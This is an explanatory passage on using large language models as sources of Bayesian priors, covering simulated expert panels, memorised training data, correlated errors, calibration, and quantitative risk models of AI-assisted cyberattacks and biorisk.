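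Another way is to simulate a panel. The analyst describes several experts, such as a malware specialist from an antivirus laboratory, and the model answers once in each role. The analyst can then pool the answers, or give the model a summary of them for a second round, as in the Delphi method.

An analyst can also infer a language model's prior from its predictions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 by using each answer to generate the next question. For the seals, an analyst would pick any failure rate, simulate a test of ten seals at that rate, show the model the result and ask it to estimate the rate. The analyst would then simulate a new test at the estimated rate and repeat the process. If each answer is a random draw from a posterior that follows Bayes' rule, the estimates are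 eventually distributed according to the model's prior.

That condition is doubtful. Capstick and colleagues could check it on two medical data sets, and an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave answers that roughly followed Bayes' rule on only one of them. The priors implied by its predictions also differed from the priors it gave when asked directly. Berger made the same complaint about human experts, whose stated quantiles and predictions rarely imply the same distribution.

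### Do these priors save data?

Capstick and colleagues used priors from language models to help detect urinary infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. They had 371 labelled days from 78 people. With priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo or a version of DeepSeek-R1, their regression was more accurate at every sample size than with a standard normal prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every weight. It needed only about 15 labels to match the accuracy that the standard normal prior reached 220 days later in the study. The data were private, so no model could have learned them. However, the sensors changed during the study, so the regression was trained on data from a later period rather than on the first labels collected. The 220 days are therefore a conversion from numbers of labels to time.

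A standard normal prior is also easy to beat. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) added stronger alternatives, including priors centred on zero whose width is estimated from the data, and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives the typical prediction error after training on 20 examples. The New York figure is for Gemini and the others are for Claude.

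| Data | Standard normal prior | Best prior without a language model | Language model's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| New York housing, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California housing, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 |

For diabetes, the language model's prior cut the error by 0.126 compared with the standard normal prior, but setting the prior's width from the 20 patients' data cut it by 0.120. Some of the saving in the infection study might therefore have been possible without a language model. On the real California data, the language model's prior did much worse than the best alternative, but the order reversed when a few extreme houses were left out. On 18 other problems, which Zou and Liu chose by a fixed rule, the language model's prior helped on six and hurt on four.

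Much of the error arose because the models gave each feature's effect on its own, whereas a regression weight is the feature's effect with the other features held fixed. For example, larger houses have more rooms and cost more, but an extra room in a house of the same size may add nothing to the price. A human expert could easily make the same mistake. Zou and Liu also tried a robust mixture like the one for the engineer's prior, in which the data determine how much weight the language model's prior gets. This kept the extra error within 7.5 per cent on all 18 problems.

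*How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (Arai, Selby and colleagues, 2025) uses priors from a language model to analyse side effects in clinical trials across several hospitals. These priors predicted the trial data consistently better than priors from a meta-analysis, and the researchers conclude that trials could recruit substantially fewer patients. Better prediction is encouraging, but it does not show that a smaller trial would lead to the right decision about a drug.

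Earlier results were mixed. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral models. They asked for the typical December weather in 25 cities and counted how many days of records a simple statistical model needed to predict it better than the language models did. In many cases two days were enough, the minimum for calculating a standard deviation. They also asked the models the questions that Stefan and colleagues had put to six psychologists. GPT-4's priors implied effects about twice as large as those of most other models, and asking a model to play different specialists made no noticeable difference.

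Claude Opus 4.7 is the newest model named in these studies, and stronger ones have appeared since. Newer models may give more accurate priors, but they have also trained on more of the data sets that researchers use for testing.

### When the training text contains the data

If a model's training text included the data set, its prior already reflects the data, and updating on them counts the same evidence twice. Capstick and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the column names and opening rows of four public medical data sets and asked it to continue. It reproduced the next rows of two of them exactly but could not reproduce rows from the middle. A model can also learn a data set's conclusions without its rows, because hundreds of tutorials describe which features raise or lower the outcome in standard example data sets.

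*HapBO* (2026), which uses language models to guide searches for the best settings of a system, tests whether a model is recalling answers. When told the name of an artificial function common in such research, the model gave the exact location of the function's best value. On real tuning problems, its blind guesses were only partly right, which suggests general knowledge rather than recall.

Researchers can avoid the problem of memorisation by using private data or data newer than the model. The language model's prior gave its clearest gain on New York housing data that postdated the model's training, so these priors contain more than memorised answers. Zou and Liu also hid the feature names, and Claude Opus 4.7 then returned the standard normal prior every time, which shows that its useful information came from the names.

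An engineer who has already seen the test results causes the same double counting, but a facilitator can ask whether the engineer has seen them. Nobody outside the company that trained a model can check everything in its training text. The pump company's own test would not be counted twice because it is unpublished, but a language model might repeat the supplier's published claims, which the engineer also read in the file.

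### Twenty answers are not twenty experts

Repeated answers from language models provide much less information than a panel of independent experts, because their errors are highly correlated. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors of different answers, whether they repeated the question, reworded it or switched to another company's model. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. By the formula for correlated experts, 20 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.92 are worth about 1.08 independent ones.

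Suppose the company asks a model about the seals 20 times and gets Beta(2,18) every time. Adding these together as if they were separate records would give Beta(40,360), a prior equivalent to data on 400 seals. Three failures among ten seals would then raise the mean only from 0.10 to 0.105, when they should raise it to 0.167, the result of using Beta(2,18) once.

Giving a model different roles adds little variety to its estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran panels of five simulated experts on several models. Estimates from two roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and those from the same role on two models by 4.8. After a round of feedback, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points, so agreement within a simulated panel is very weak evidence that it is accurate. Human experts can also agree without being accurate, because they read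 the same papers and repeat each other's mistakes.

### Wording and confidence

Lorenz and Fritz show how an ambiguous question can mislead. They asked how much a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands money, would collect with help from AI. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, although the question was about those who pay. When the researchers reworded it, estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came within 6 per cent of a human panel's median. People misread questions too, which is why the company had to define a seal failure before questioning the engineer, but correcting a question and asking a language model again takes only minutes.

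Some researchers measure uncertainty by how much a model's output varies between wordings of a prompt. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) widens the prior when the model's internal scores for a positive or negative effect vary more between rewordings. If errors are as strongly correlated across rewordings as Zou and Liu found, that prior will usually be too narrow.

Models' stated uncertainty is also unreliable. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions about health, personality and jobs to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' 95 per cent ranges contained the true answer only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but making models reason for longer brought no consistent improvement. Human specialists are usually overconfident too, but even the best model did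 only about as well as the worst groups of specialists.

Hobor and colleagues largely corrected this with conformal prediction, which widens the ranges according to past errors. The analyst first asks the model questions with known answers and divides each error by the width of the stated range. Suppose that 95 per cent of the errors are smaller than 1.8 widths. If the model then estimates 40 per cent with a range of 35 to 45, the corrected range extends 18 points either side, from 22 to 58. A language model can answer hundreds of test questions, far more than a human expert would, so the analyst can measure its errors more precisely. The correction works only if the test questions resemble the real one and their answers were not in the training text.

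### Risk models of AI misuse

Analysts have already used simulated experts to estimate how much AI helps criminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities that each step of the attack works, given that the previous step did. A Bayesian network links all these quantities to the hardest test task that the attackers' AI can solve.

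Nine security experts used the IDEA protocol to fill in one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. For the other eight models, the researchers used five simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware model, which both panels filled in, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70 per cent lower. The model multiplies these three numbers, so halving all of them would cut the total risk to an eighth. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

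In two of the other models, AI appeared to reduce the total risk, partly because the simulated experts had replaced lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones that left out rare, very costly attacks. Lorenz and Fritz later repeated the ransomware panel with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The simulated experts' probabilities again agreed well with the human experts' and their counts again did not, but this time Claude's counts for the more capable AI systems were higher than the human ones. The ambiguous ransom question may explain part of the original gap.

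Nobody has checked either panel against actual attacks, because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often do not report what happened to them. The eight models without a human panel use simulated estimates that one expert reviewed for plausibility. All nine assume that attackers can use an AI's full abilities and that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

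Agreement with human experts is also a weak test when the experts may be wrong. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.
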